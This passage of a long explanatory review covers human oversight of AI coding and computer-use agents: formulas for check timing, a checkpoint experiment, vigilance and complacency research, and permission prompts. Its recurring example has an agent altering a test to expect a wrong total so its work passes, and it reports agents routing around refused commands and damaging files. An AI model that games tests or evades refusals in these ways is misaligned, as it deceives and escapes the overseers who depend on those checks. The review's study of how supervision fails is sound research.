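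If the user looks every *T* minutes, looking costs *c*/*T* per minute of running time. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts for half the interval, or *T*/2 minutes, and causes *kT*/2 minutes of rework. With *r* faults per minute, the rework comes to *rkT*/2 per minute. The total cost per minute is therefore

*c*/*T* + *rkT*/2.

Looking less often lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

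*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*)).

If each look takes two minutes, faults occur once an hour, and each minute of delay adds a minute of rework, then *T* is √240, or about 15 minutes. In an hour of running time, the user would spend nearly eight minutes looking and nearly eight on rework.

The interval doesn't need to be exact. If the user looks twice or half as often as the formula suggests, the total time lost rises by only a quarter, from about 15 minutes an hour to about 19. Because the formula takes a square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many faults still needs half as many looks, one every half hour instead of every quarter of an hour.

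The value of *k* depends on whose time counts. If the agent does all the rework while the user works on something else, a minute of rework may bother the user far less than a minute spent reading a trace. Counting each of the agent's minutes as a quarter of one of the user's would also lengthen the interval to about half an hour.

### One look halfway through

Many users will look in once, if at all. Suppose a run lasts *L* minutes, and the user looks in at the halfway point and notices an existing fault with probability *p*. Suppose also that a careful review at the end catches any remaining faults.

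The first half of the run produces *rL*/2 faults on average. Each one that the user spots gets corrected *L*/2 minutes earlier than it otherwise would, which saves *kL*/2 minutes of rework. The look therefore saves

(*rL*/2) × *p* × (*kL*/2) = *rkpL*²/4

minutes, before subtracting the cost of looking. The saving grows with the square of the run's length, because a run that is twice as long has twice as many faults by the halfway point, and each of them would have twice as long to do damage. The table uses the same invented figures as before, with one fault an hour, one minute of rework per minute of delay and two minutes per look.

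| Length of run | Minutes saved by a look halfway | Chance of spotting a fault needed to repay the look |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4*p* | the look never pays |
| 25 minutes | 2.6*p* | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 15*p* | 13% |
| 120 minutes | 60*p* | 3% |

On these figures, a ten-minute run isn't worth checking, but a two-hour run is worth one look even if the user usually misses what is wrong. The 25-minute invoice repair falls in between. A developer who knows the code and reads the trace easily might save just enough time to make up for looking, but someone who finds the trace too dense to follow, as many of Pu and colleagues' interviewees did, would waste their time.

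An unreadable trace lowers *p* and makes each look take longer. A readable trace can also mislead. In one hotel booking, an agent's list of actions said it had chosen 4 July, but the screenshot showed that it had selected 9 July. A user who read only the list could not have spotted the fault.

The midpoint is the best time to look in only if faults arise evenly throughout the run. In that case, looking in after *x* minutes gives a saving proportional to *x*(*L* − *x*), which is largest when *x* is half of *L*. If the agent misunderstood the instruction, the fault is there from the start, and the best time to catch it is as soon as it becomes visible. Reviewing a plan before the run is another way to catch such a fault early. In the invoice example, however, the agent altered the test only after it had edited the code and seen a test fail, so a developer who looked in halfway through might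 have found nothing wrong.

### Where the calculation fails

The most serious problem with the calculation is that it assumes damage builds up minute by minute. That suits an agent that keeps writing code on top of a mistake, but not harm that happens immediately and can't be undone. If an agent sends four hundred wrong invoices in the twentieth minute, checking in the twenty-first can't undo any of them. No interval between checks is short enough for such cases, because someone has to stop the action before the agent takes it, or the agent must be unable to take it.

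Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how many mistakes an agent could have made. An agent that waits three hours for an automated build makes no new decisions in that time, and a user who checks every 15 minutes will see the same screen a dozen times. Counting decisions or steps would be better, but a user in a meeting can only keep track of the time.

Agents sometimes find and fix their own mistakes, and then an early look takes the user's time without saving any. But a final review rarely catches everything, so an earlier look is more valuable if the user would recognise a mistake, because it gives them another chance to notice it.

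Finally, users don't know how often their agent goes wrong, and they may misjudge it. Participants in the experiment described below considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected to check on it rarely, but agents often failed at it.

### Scheduling the checks

Instead of leaving all this to the user, the agent can stop at chosen points and ask the user to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where those points should be and tested their answer on people.

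The researchers first observed eight people using existing agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, editing an image and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the five tasks, the participants checked the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. When the result was wrong, they typically read through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. But they did not want to approve everything either, and one would rather have done the task alone than check each of the agent's steps.

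In five of the 40 trials, the participant failed to find the error. In three of these, all involving a cooking game, participants could see that the result was wrong but not where the agent had made its mistake. The agent had carried on afterward, and they had expected it to correct itself later.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that counts steps instead of minutes. The agent gets each step right with a given probability, and after a mistake, every later step counts as wrong until the user intervenes. The model gives the expected time to go from any point in the run to any later one, which includes the time to check the result and, if it is wrong, to read back through the steps, explain the correction and let the agent redo the work. A program works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the shortest expected total time.

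The model behaves much like the simpler formula. It places checkpoints further apart when checking takes longer or when errors are quick to find and repair, and closer together around steps where the agent is unreliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step if the agent got at most 70% of steps right. If the agent got 99% right, the only checkpoint was at the end.

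Longer runs can make checkpoints useful even for more accurate agents. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, roughly as often as an agent with 90% accuracy completes ten. In the simulation, checking a result takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing it takes ten. With those timings, the simple formula would put a checkpoint at about every twelfth step of the 100-step run.

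Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating an agent's accuracy from published test results at first, then updating the estimate as the agent succeeds or fails in the user's own setting. An unfamiliar agent would then stop often at first, and less often as it built up a record. Their experiment did not include this updating.

### What 48 people did with checkpoints

The experiment used a simulated agent so that every participant saw the same work at the same speed. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, watched it fill shopping carts, edit images and play the cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. In each of these trials the agent made a mistake early, midway or late, which the participants had to find and have the agent correct. Everyone also did one task without a mistake,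 so that they could not be sure there would always be one.

Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checkpoints and 265 seconds when participants checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. Participants spent more time on checks in total but less on each one, because they had only the latest steps to consider. They spent 17% less time searching for the error, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred to check at the end, and two had no preference.

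The saving depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors, because the user had to check work that was still correct and the final check would soon have caught the mistake anyway. This supports the advice to look early, at least for tasks in which one mistake spoils everything that follows.

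The average probably overstates how much time checkpoints would save in ordinary use. The comparison included only trials with an error, because the error-free tasks had no counterpart. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and a checkpoint would only add time to those. A more reliable agent would have more such runs. The participants' preference may also be partly due to having just dealt with six errors in about 15 minutes.

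The experiment measured time, and in the model behind it, anyone who checks a wrong result notices the error. The experiment therefore can't show whether checkpoints make supervision more effective when errors are hard to recognise. Mistakes also had no consequence beyond the time needed to redo the work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can cost money or do irreversible harm, and suggest studying checkpoints that are compulsory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

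The researchers also did not vary the length of a run separately from the type of task, and none of the tasks took much more than a few minutes. The participants had nothing else to do, so they were there whenever the agent stopped. If a developer is in a meeting when an agent stops for a check, the agent may sit idle until they come back. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, one wait in ten lasted 20 minutes or more, which is over 30 times the average time saved in this experiment.

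## Why people stop noticing faults in reliable systems

People who watch machines often look straight at a fault without noticing it, or are thinking about something else when it appears. Zhou and colleagues leave out these failures by assuming in their model that anyone who checks a wrong result notices the error. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1940s, mostly with radar-like displays and flight simulators. The classic experiments did not involve AI agents. Unlike a radar operator, someone using an AI agent can reread the trace and can usually pause the run.

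### The first half hour

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people sit alone for two hours and watch a pointer move around a blank clock face. It moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. People caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 74% in the second, and only slightly fewer after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

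Breaks and feedback helped people keep up their performance. A telephone call partway through, urging them to do better, also restored it for a while. But *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) concludes from decades of research that vigilance declines quickly and reliably, and that motivation often can't prevent it.

Someone who watches an agent's trace scroll past for 25 minutes is doing a similar task. Nearly every step is routine, and most need no response. But unlike the double jump, which was over in a second and left no record, the altered test in the invoice example stays in the trace, so a lapse of attention does less harm if the user goes back and reads what they missed. A user who thinks they have watched the whole run may see no reason to go back.

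Mackworth's clock experiments measured whether people notice a signal they already know to look for. That is only part of effective supervision, because a developer can look directly at an altered test and mistake it for routine maintenance.

### When the machine does the watching

An agent usually checks some of its own work, for example by running tests, so its user is often looking for whatever those checks missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a similar task. In two experiments, 40 people used a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions and had to catch system malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. In the first experiment, participants also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand.

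For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 14 of every 16 or only 9 of 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this *complacency*. The term *automation complacency* now commonly means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. But the constant group included people whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions, so a steady pattern may dull attention even when the machine isn't very good.

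When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Having other work was therefore an essential part of the problem.

Even the better routine failed about twice every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants that it was fallible. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) removed those reminders in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, in which the automation failed once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The single-failure design is closer to a long agent run with one serious mistake, because no earlier failure puts the user on guard.

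A user who answers email while an agent runs divides their attention much as the participants did. But email can wait while the user reads the trace, whereas the participants had to keep steering. Agents also do some tasks much better than others, so working with one may be more like working with the changing routine, which kept people more alert. That would help only if users noticed when the agent was doing a task it handles less well.

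### The dispute over complacency

People can miss a fault without being careless. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that people with several things to watch have to divide their attention, and that looking less often at a reliable machine can be the right way to do it. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missed signals when the real cause may be poor design.

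Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss things. Suppose a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and someone's other duties make it best to look at it every 30 seconds. They will miss two warnings out of three without neglecting anything. To show that someone was complacent, researchers would have to work out how often that person should have looked, given the likely faults, the harm those faults could do and the person's other work, and then show that the person looked less often.

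The two explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by recording where people look.

| What researchers could measure or change | If people sample sensibly | If people are complacent |
|---|---|---|
| How often they look, compared with the best rate given what they know | close to the best rate | clearly less often |
| Faults become more costly but no more frequent | they look more often | they barely change |
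| The machine visibly becomes less reliable | they soon look more often | they go on looking rarely |

Parasuraman and colleagues' results don't settle whether people sample reliable systems sensibly. In the second experiment, people had nothing else to do and detected failures efficiently. This fits sensible sampling, since looking took no time from other work. The difference between constant and changing reliability is harder to explain, because the routines failed about equally often on average. Still, people have a good reason to look more often when a machine's reliability keeps changing, since each look helps them tell whether it is currently more or less reliable.

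*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if growing complacency explained their poor results. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That would undercut the argument that a reliable machine needs fewer checks, but the result depends on the penalties a model assigns to checking and to missing a fault. Under the formula for timing checks in the previous section, for instance, people should check less often when faults are rarer.

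*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides more direct evidence of complacency. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Participants checked less than they needed to fully verify the diagnoses, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong one. Moray and Inagaki could still reply that fully verifying every diagnosis isn't necessarily the best use of a person's time.

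A third possibility is that people sample sensibly but start from a wrong estimate of the risk. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site safely while trains were running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, even though one safe walk is very little evidence about a rare danger.

Users of agents can make the same mistake with much longer records. An agent that makes a serious error in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without one. Users also miss some errors and count those runs as successes, whereas the track workers could hardly miss a train. A user may therefore check as often as their experience justifies, but too rarely for the agent's true error rate.

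No one has tested either reading in this way on people who use agents, although the test would be fairly easy. Software can log when a user opens the trace, and researchers could vary the agent's fault rate and how much harm each fault causes.

### Faults too rare to expect

People also miss rare things when they are looking directly at them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. With tools so rare, people quickly got used to answering "no" and often stopped searching too soon.

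People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. When one image in ten contained a tool, people would miss 1.6 tools per hundred images. When one in a hundred did, they would miss 0.3. Making tools ten times rarer therefore cut the number missed by a factor of about five. If the same held for agents, a more reliable agent would leave fewer unnoticed faults, but the drop would be smaller than the drop in its total faults. Users could lose this benefit by giving a more reliable agent riskier work.

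Some of these misses may be errors in responding rather than in seeing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let participants change their previous answer, and participants caught many of their own mistakes. They had noticed the target but had already answered "no" out of habit. However, when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves.

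People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these rare items, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players would also have had less practice recognising the rarest items, so not expecting to see them may not explain the whole gap.

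In agent traces, too, failed commands and small corrections are common, and users soon learn to spot them. It is much rarer for an agent to change a test to expect a wrong total. If an agent takes 40 steps per run and changes a test this way in one run out of 20, only one step in 800 (0.125%) contains the fault. A user who skips the trace and only checks at the end whether any test has changed will find a change in one run out of 20, so the fault is much less rare for that user than for someone who reads every step.

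The image searches also differ from supervising an agent because each image took a few seconds and was unrelated to the one before. Steps in an agent's trace follow from each other, so a careful reader may notice when something doesn't fit, such as a test that failed and later passed although the agent had not touched the invoicing code in between.

### Pilots who knew they were being watched

Airline pilots are trained to monitor, and their lives depend on it. Yet in 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in an indicator light with a burned-out bulb while their aircraft slowly descended into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots responsible for monitoring, including calling out altitudes as the plane climbs or descends.

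In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had sixteen Boeing 747 pilots monitor routine flights in a full-motion simulator while a researcher sat behind them. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but they missed 35 of 142 altitude callouts (25%), and only one pilot missed none.

The pilots did not get worse at monitoring over time, although each period lasted about 16 minutes, long enough for a decline to appear in most laboratory studies. Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots never had to stare at the instruments for long, because radio calls and other duties kept interrupting them. About every two minutes, the researcher also asked them what they were thinking about, which may have helped keep them alert.

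Interruptions also caused pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were free to monitor, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. Even so, 20 of the 35 missed callouts came when the pilot had nothing else to do.

Mind-wandering may account for some of the missed callouts. Pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight in 36% of their answers. During the approach to the airport, they had breaks between altitude changes and mostly let their minds wander after making a callout, so it did little harm. During the earlier descent, each altitude followed directly on the last, which left no safe time for mind-wandering. Their minds wandered anyway, and off-task thoughts were associated with missed callouts. The experiment can't show that the wandering caused the misses, because the researchers asked about thoughts before and after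 the callouts but never at the moment a callout was due.

Users can take similar breaks during an agent run, for example while an automated build is running. The danger is that they may not start paying attention again when the agent resumes work.

In other respects the pilots had an easier task than someone supervising an agent. They knew which altitudes to call out and had done so for thousands of hours, but still missed a quarter of the callouts. However, unlike a pilot who has missed a callout, a user who has been daydreaming can scroll back.

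### Out of the loop

Watching a system instead of operating it also affects how well a person understands it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators then get less practice but need more skill than before when something goes wrong. They also need to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that process plant operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

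Researchers call the resulting difficulty the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that recommends choices based on stored rules. Some participants made the decisions themselves with the program's advice, and others let the program make some or all of them. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

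People who had given up more control took longer to decide after the failure. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following it.

This may be the closest parallel to an agent run, because rereading the trace doesn't solve it. A developer who returns to the invoice repair can read every step and still not know why the agent chose the new total, because they never worked through the problem themselves. Some students in Chen and colleagues' experiment described a similar difficulty.

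Slow decisions matter much less with an agent that only edits files, because the developer can stop it and spend an hour working out what happened. A plant operator has to act while the plant keeps running. Supervising agents that trade, send messages or run live systems is more like operating the plant.

### Do agents wear down their supervisors' skills?

Bainbridge's argument about lost practice concerns a decline over years rather than minutes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to AI agents. Supervising an agent takes critical judgement, knowledge of the subject and an understanding of what the agent is doing. They argue that continued use of agents weakens all three, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They conclude that developers should give the mental demands on supervisors as much weight as the agent's abilities.

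Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no experiment of their own, so the strength of their argument depends on the research they cite. Some of that research concerns agents, such as the interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers taking shortcuts in review. Mitchell and colleagues also quote developers who describe supervising coding agents as dull work, one of whom called it "stultifying". Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and warn that an agent's small mistakes can spread through many connected systems before anyone steps in.

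These accounts show that people find agents hard to supervise and take shortcuts, but nobody tested the same people before and after they started using agents, so the accounts are not evidence that anyone's skill has declined. Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the laboratory study, so the direct evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other tools as evidence for the decline. They cite research linking the use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and an experiment that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less connectivity while a tool is helping doesn't necessarily mean a person thinks less well without it. Writing an essay is also a different task from supervising a long series of actions.

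Better evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without the AI. The researchers did not assign doctors to use the AI, so another change over those months, such as in workload, may explain part of the drop.

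A second study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, concerns skills that people never acquire. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant answered questions in a chat rather than working on its own. People might learn even less with an agent that does the whole task, but the experiment did not test one.

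Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they offer no measurements of it. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely. The loop is plausible because language models already tend to flatter users, and users prefer models that do, but nobody has shown that tired users' approvals have changed how an agent behaves.

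They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The contrast with search is weaker for a user who reviews the work only at the end, since that user is also evaluating a finished result.

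Anthropic's data also show some sign of adaptation, since experienced users of Claude Code tend to interrupt the agent instead of approving each action. They may have learned where to direct their attention, or they may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The number of interruptions doesn't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out the faults that users missed.

A fairly simple study could test the central claim. Researchers could measure how well developers find planted faults without help, assign some of them to work with agents for several months, and then test everyone again. If the agent users got worse at this than the others did, the result would show that agents wear down the skill. Also testing both groups on finding faults in an agent's trace would show whether practice at supervising makes up for some of the loss.

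## Permission prompts and approval by habit

Someone watching a trace has to notice faults while the agent keeps working. With a *permission prompt*, the agent asks the user to allow one specific action and waits for the answer, so it can't take that action while the user is distracted or away. But the run can't continue until the user responds, and the prompt only helps if they examine what they approve.

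### What happens at a prompt

Claude Code long worked this way by default. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the software around the model checks it against a list of rules before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches go ahead without a prompt because they can't change anything. For most other actions, the run pauses and the user sees the proposed edit or command. They can allow it once, allow it and tell the software not to ask again, or refuse.

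In the invoice repair, a prompt would show the developer the old and new totals when the agent tried to change the test, and they could stop the fault before it happened. But they would have to know the correct total, and by then they might already have approved a dozen harmless edits.

Commands are harder to judge than edits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed research proposals and commercial products and found that most prompts in actual use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

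Refusing a request can also have unclear results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a practitioner who had turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to the specific command, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

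### Approving before leaving

A prompt that appears while the user is away stops the run. Suppose the invoice repair needs ten approvals. A developer at the desk who answers each one in five seconds adds less than a minute to the 25 minutes of work. If the developer leaves for an hour-long meeting and the first prompt appears after two minutes, they will return to find two minutes of work done and nine more prompts to come.

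Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative to these prompts, gave the same reason: if users must approve every edit and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". People who want to leave therefore have to approve actions in advance. They can write an *allow rule*, which permits all commands of a certain kind, or switch to *auto-approve*, which lets the agent act without asking each time.

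Many Claude Code users approve commands in advance or bypass permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some of these rules permitted any command. Far more permitted an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts bypassed. People also turn prompts off because they dislike clicking, so these figures don't show how many users then left their desks.

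Agents can damage files when users approve actions in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had auto-approved the actions, and in 31 the user had answered prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. We can't calculate the risk of auto-approval from these counts because they don't include the times users auto-approved actions and nothing went wrong.

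Approving an agent's actions in advance is safer in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic says that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. They add that a sandbox protects users only if someone has set it up correctly.

Users could also decide in advance which kinds of action to allow, but they may not want to commit themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Thirty-five participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for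 each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and looking at private information.

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They still got 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action, so the run would still have stalled if they had walked away. They blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, while people without rules blocked 60%. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't show why they blocked fewer. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

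### What an approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August data. An earlier Anthropic post had put the figure at 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concluded that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve prompts by habit. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects all five, along with ten others that seem unnecessary, still approves 98.5%. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts at random approves 97% and catches, on average, 0.15 of the five dangerous ones. Researchers need to know which prompts people reject to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

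The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence of approval by habit than it seems. Users have preferences about what the agent will build, so they may send back a plan because they want a different layout or forgot to mention something. They have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. The 39% shows that the users who saw plans were willing to push back, but they could have read every permission prompt just as closely and still approved nearly all of them.

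### A planted command

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

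Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow an agent's action, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table combines the two sets of decisions, using the number of cases where they disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

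Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Adding human review would therefore have made almost no difference, at least when people reviewed as these testers did.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the prompts added up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline followed the number of prompts, which isn't the same as the length of a run. A ten-hour run in a sandbox might produce three prompts, while a 20-minute run with strict settings might produce 60. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been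 the ones who clicked through prompts fastest, and they might have missed it early too.

The vendor's testers had little reason to be careful. They weren't working on their own code, would have lost nothing if the command had run, and may have wanted to finish quickly. A developer whose customer database is at risk may read more closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it built the classifier, chose the commands and sells an agent that is more useful when it can run for longer without interruption. For these reasons, 13.6% is not a good guess for developers in general, but the test does show that many professionals can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones.

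Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model rated the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in *auto mode*, where the classifier makes the decisions. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The safety systems may also have flagged more trivial cases in auto mode, which would make the share of serious ones look smaller even if auto mode were no safer.

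People did much better in Yan's experiment, where those who decided on every action blocked 60% of the ones that went beyond the task. They answered only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language with the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. Seven of the 18 actions were overreaching, so participants often had reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones, much like the people who searched baggage images for rare targets. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would accept. The kind of fault was different too. For example, 30 of 34 people approved a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which was unnecessary but hardly dangerous. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

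### Learning to click through

Psychologists use the term *habituation* for a weaker response to something that keeps repeating. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, following 102 students who installed and reviewed phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They had been told to reject any app that asked to make purchases with their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these rules.

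At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw its colours or animations change rejected 76%. All of them still knew the rules. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than someone who works with an agent may see. Their attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. If prompts from agents work the same way, someone who answers a few prompts far apart may read them more carefully than someone who answers dozens in an hour. In that respect, people might supervise a long run with few prompts better than a short one with many, though no one has tested this.

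People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security warning after their first picture, while others saw it only after dismissing 14 harmless messages about their score. Those who had dismissed the messages paid less attention to the warning and were more likely to click through it, especially when it looked like the messages. To test whether tiredness explained the effect, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and concluded that tiredness was not the cause.

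A later study, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), included two field experiments and brain imaging. It concludes that the effect can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from an ordinary notification. This matters for agents because a prompt to list files and a prompt to delete them may look the same apart from the command, so approving harmless prompts can build a habit of approving dangerous ones.

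People can easily overlook the text of a repeated prompt. In an experiment in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a summary by Vance and colleagues. A similar share of Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, blocked the planted command, but the match is probably a coincidence because the tasks were quite different.

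Users do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined over 25 million security warnings in web browsers and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Most people rarely see such warnings, which usually appear for a good reason. An agent's permission prompts are frequent and nearly always concern harmless actions, so users learn that a prompt rarely means danger.

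### What practitioners do with prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

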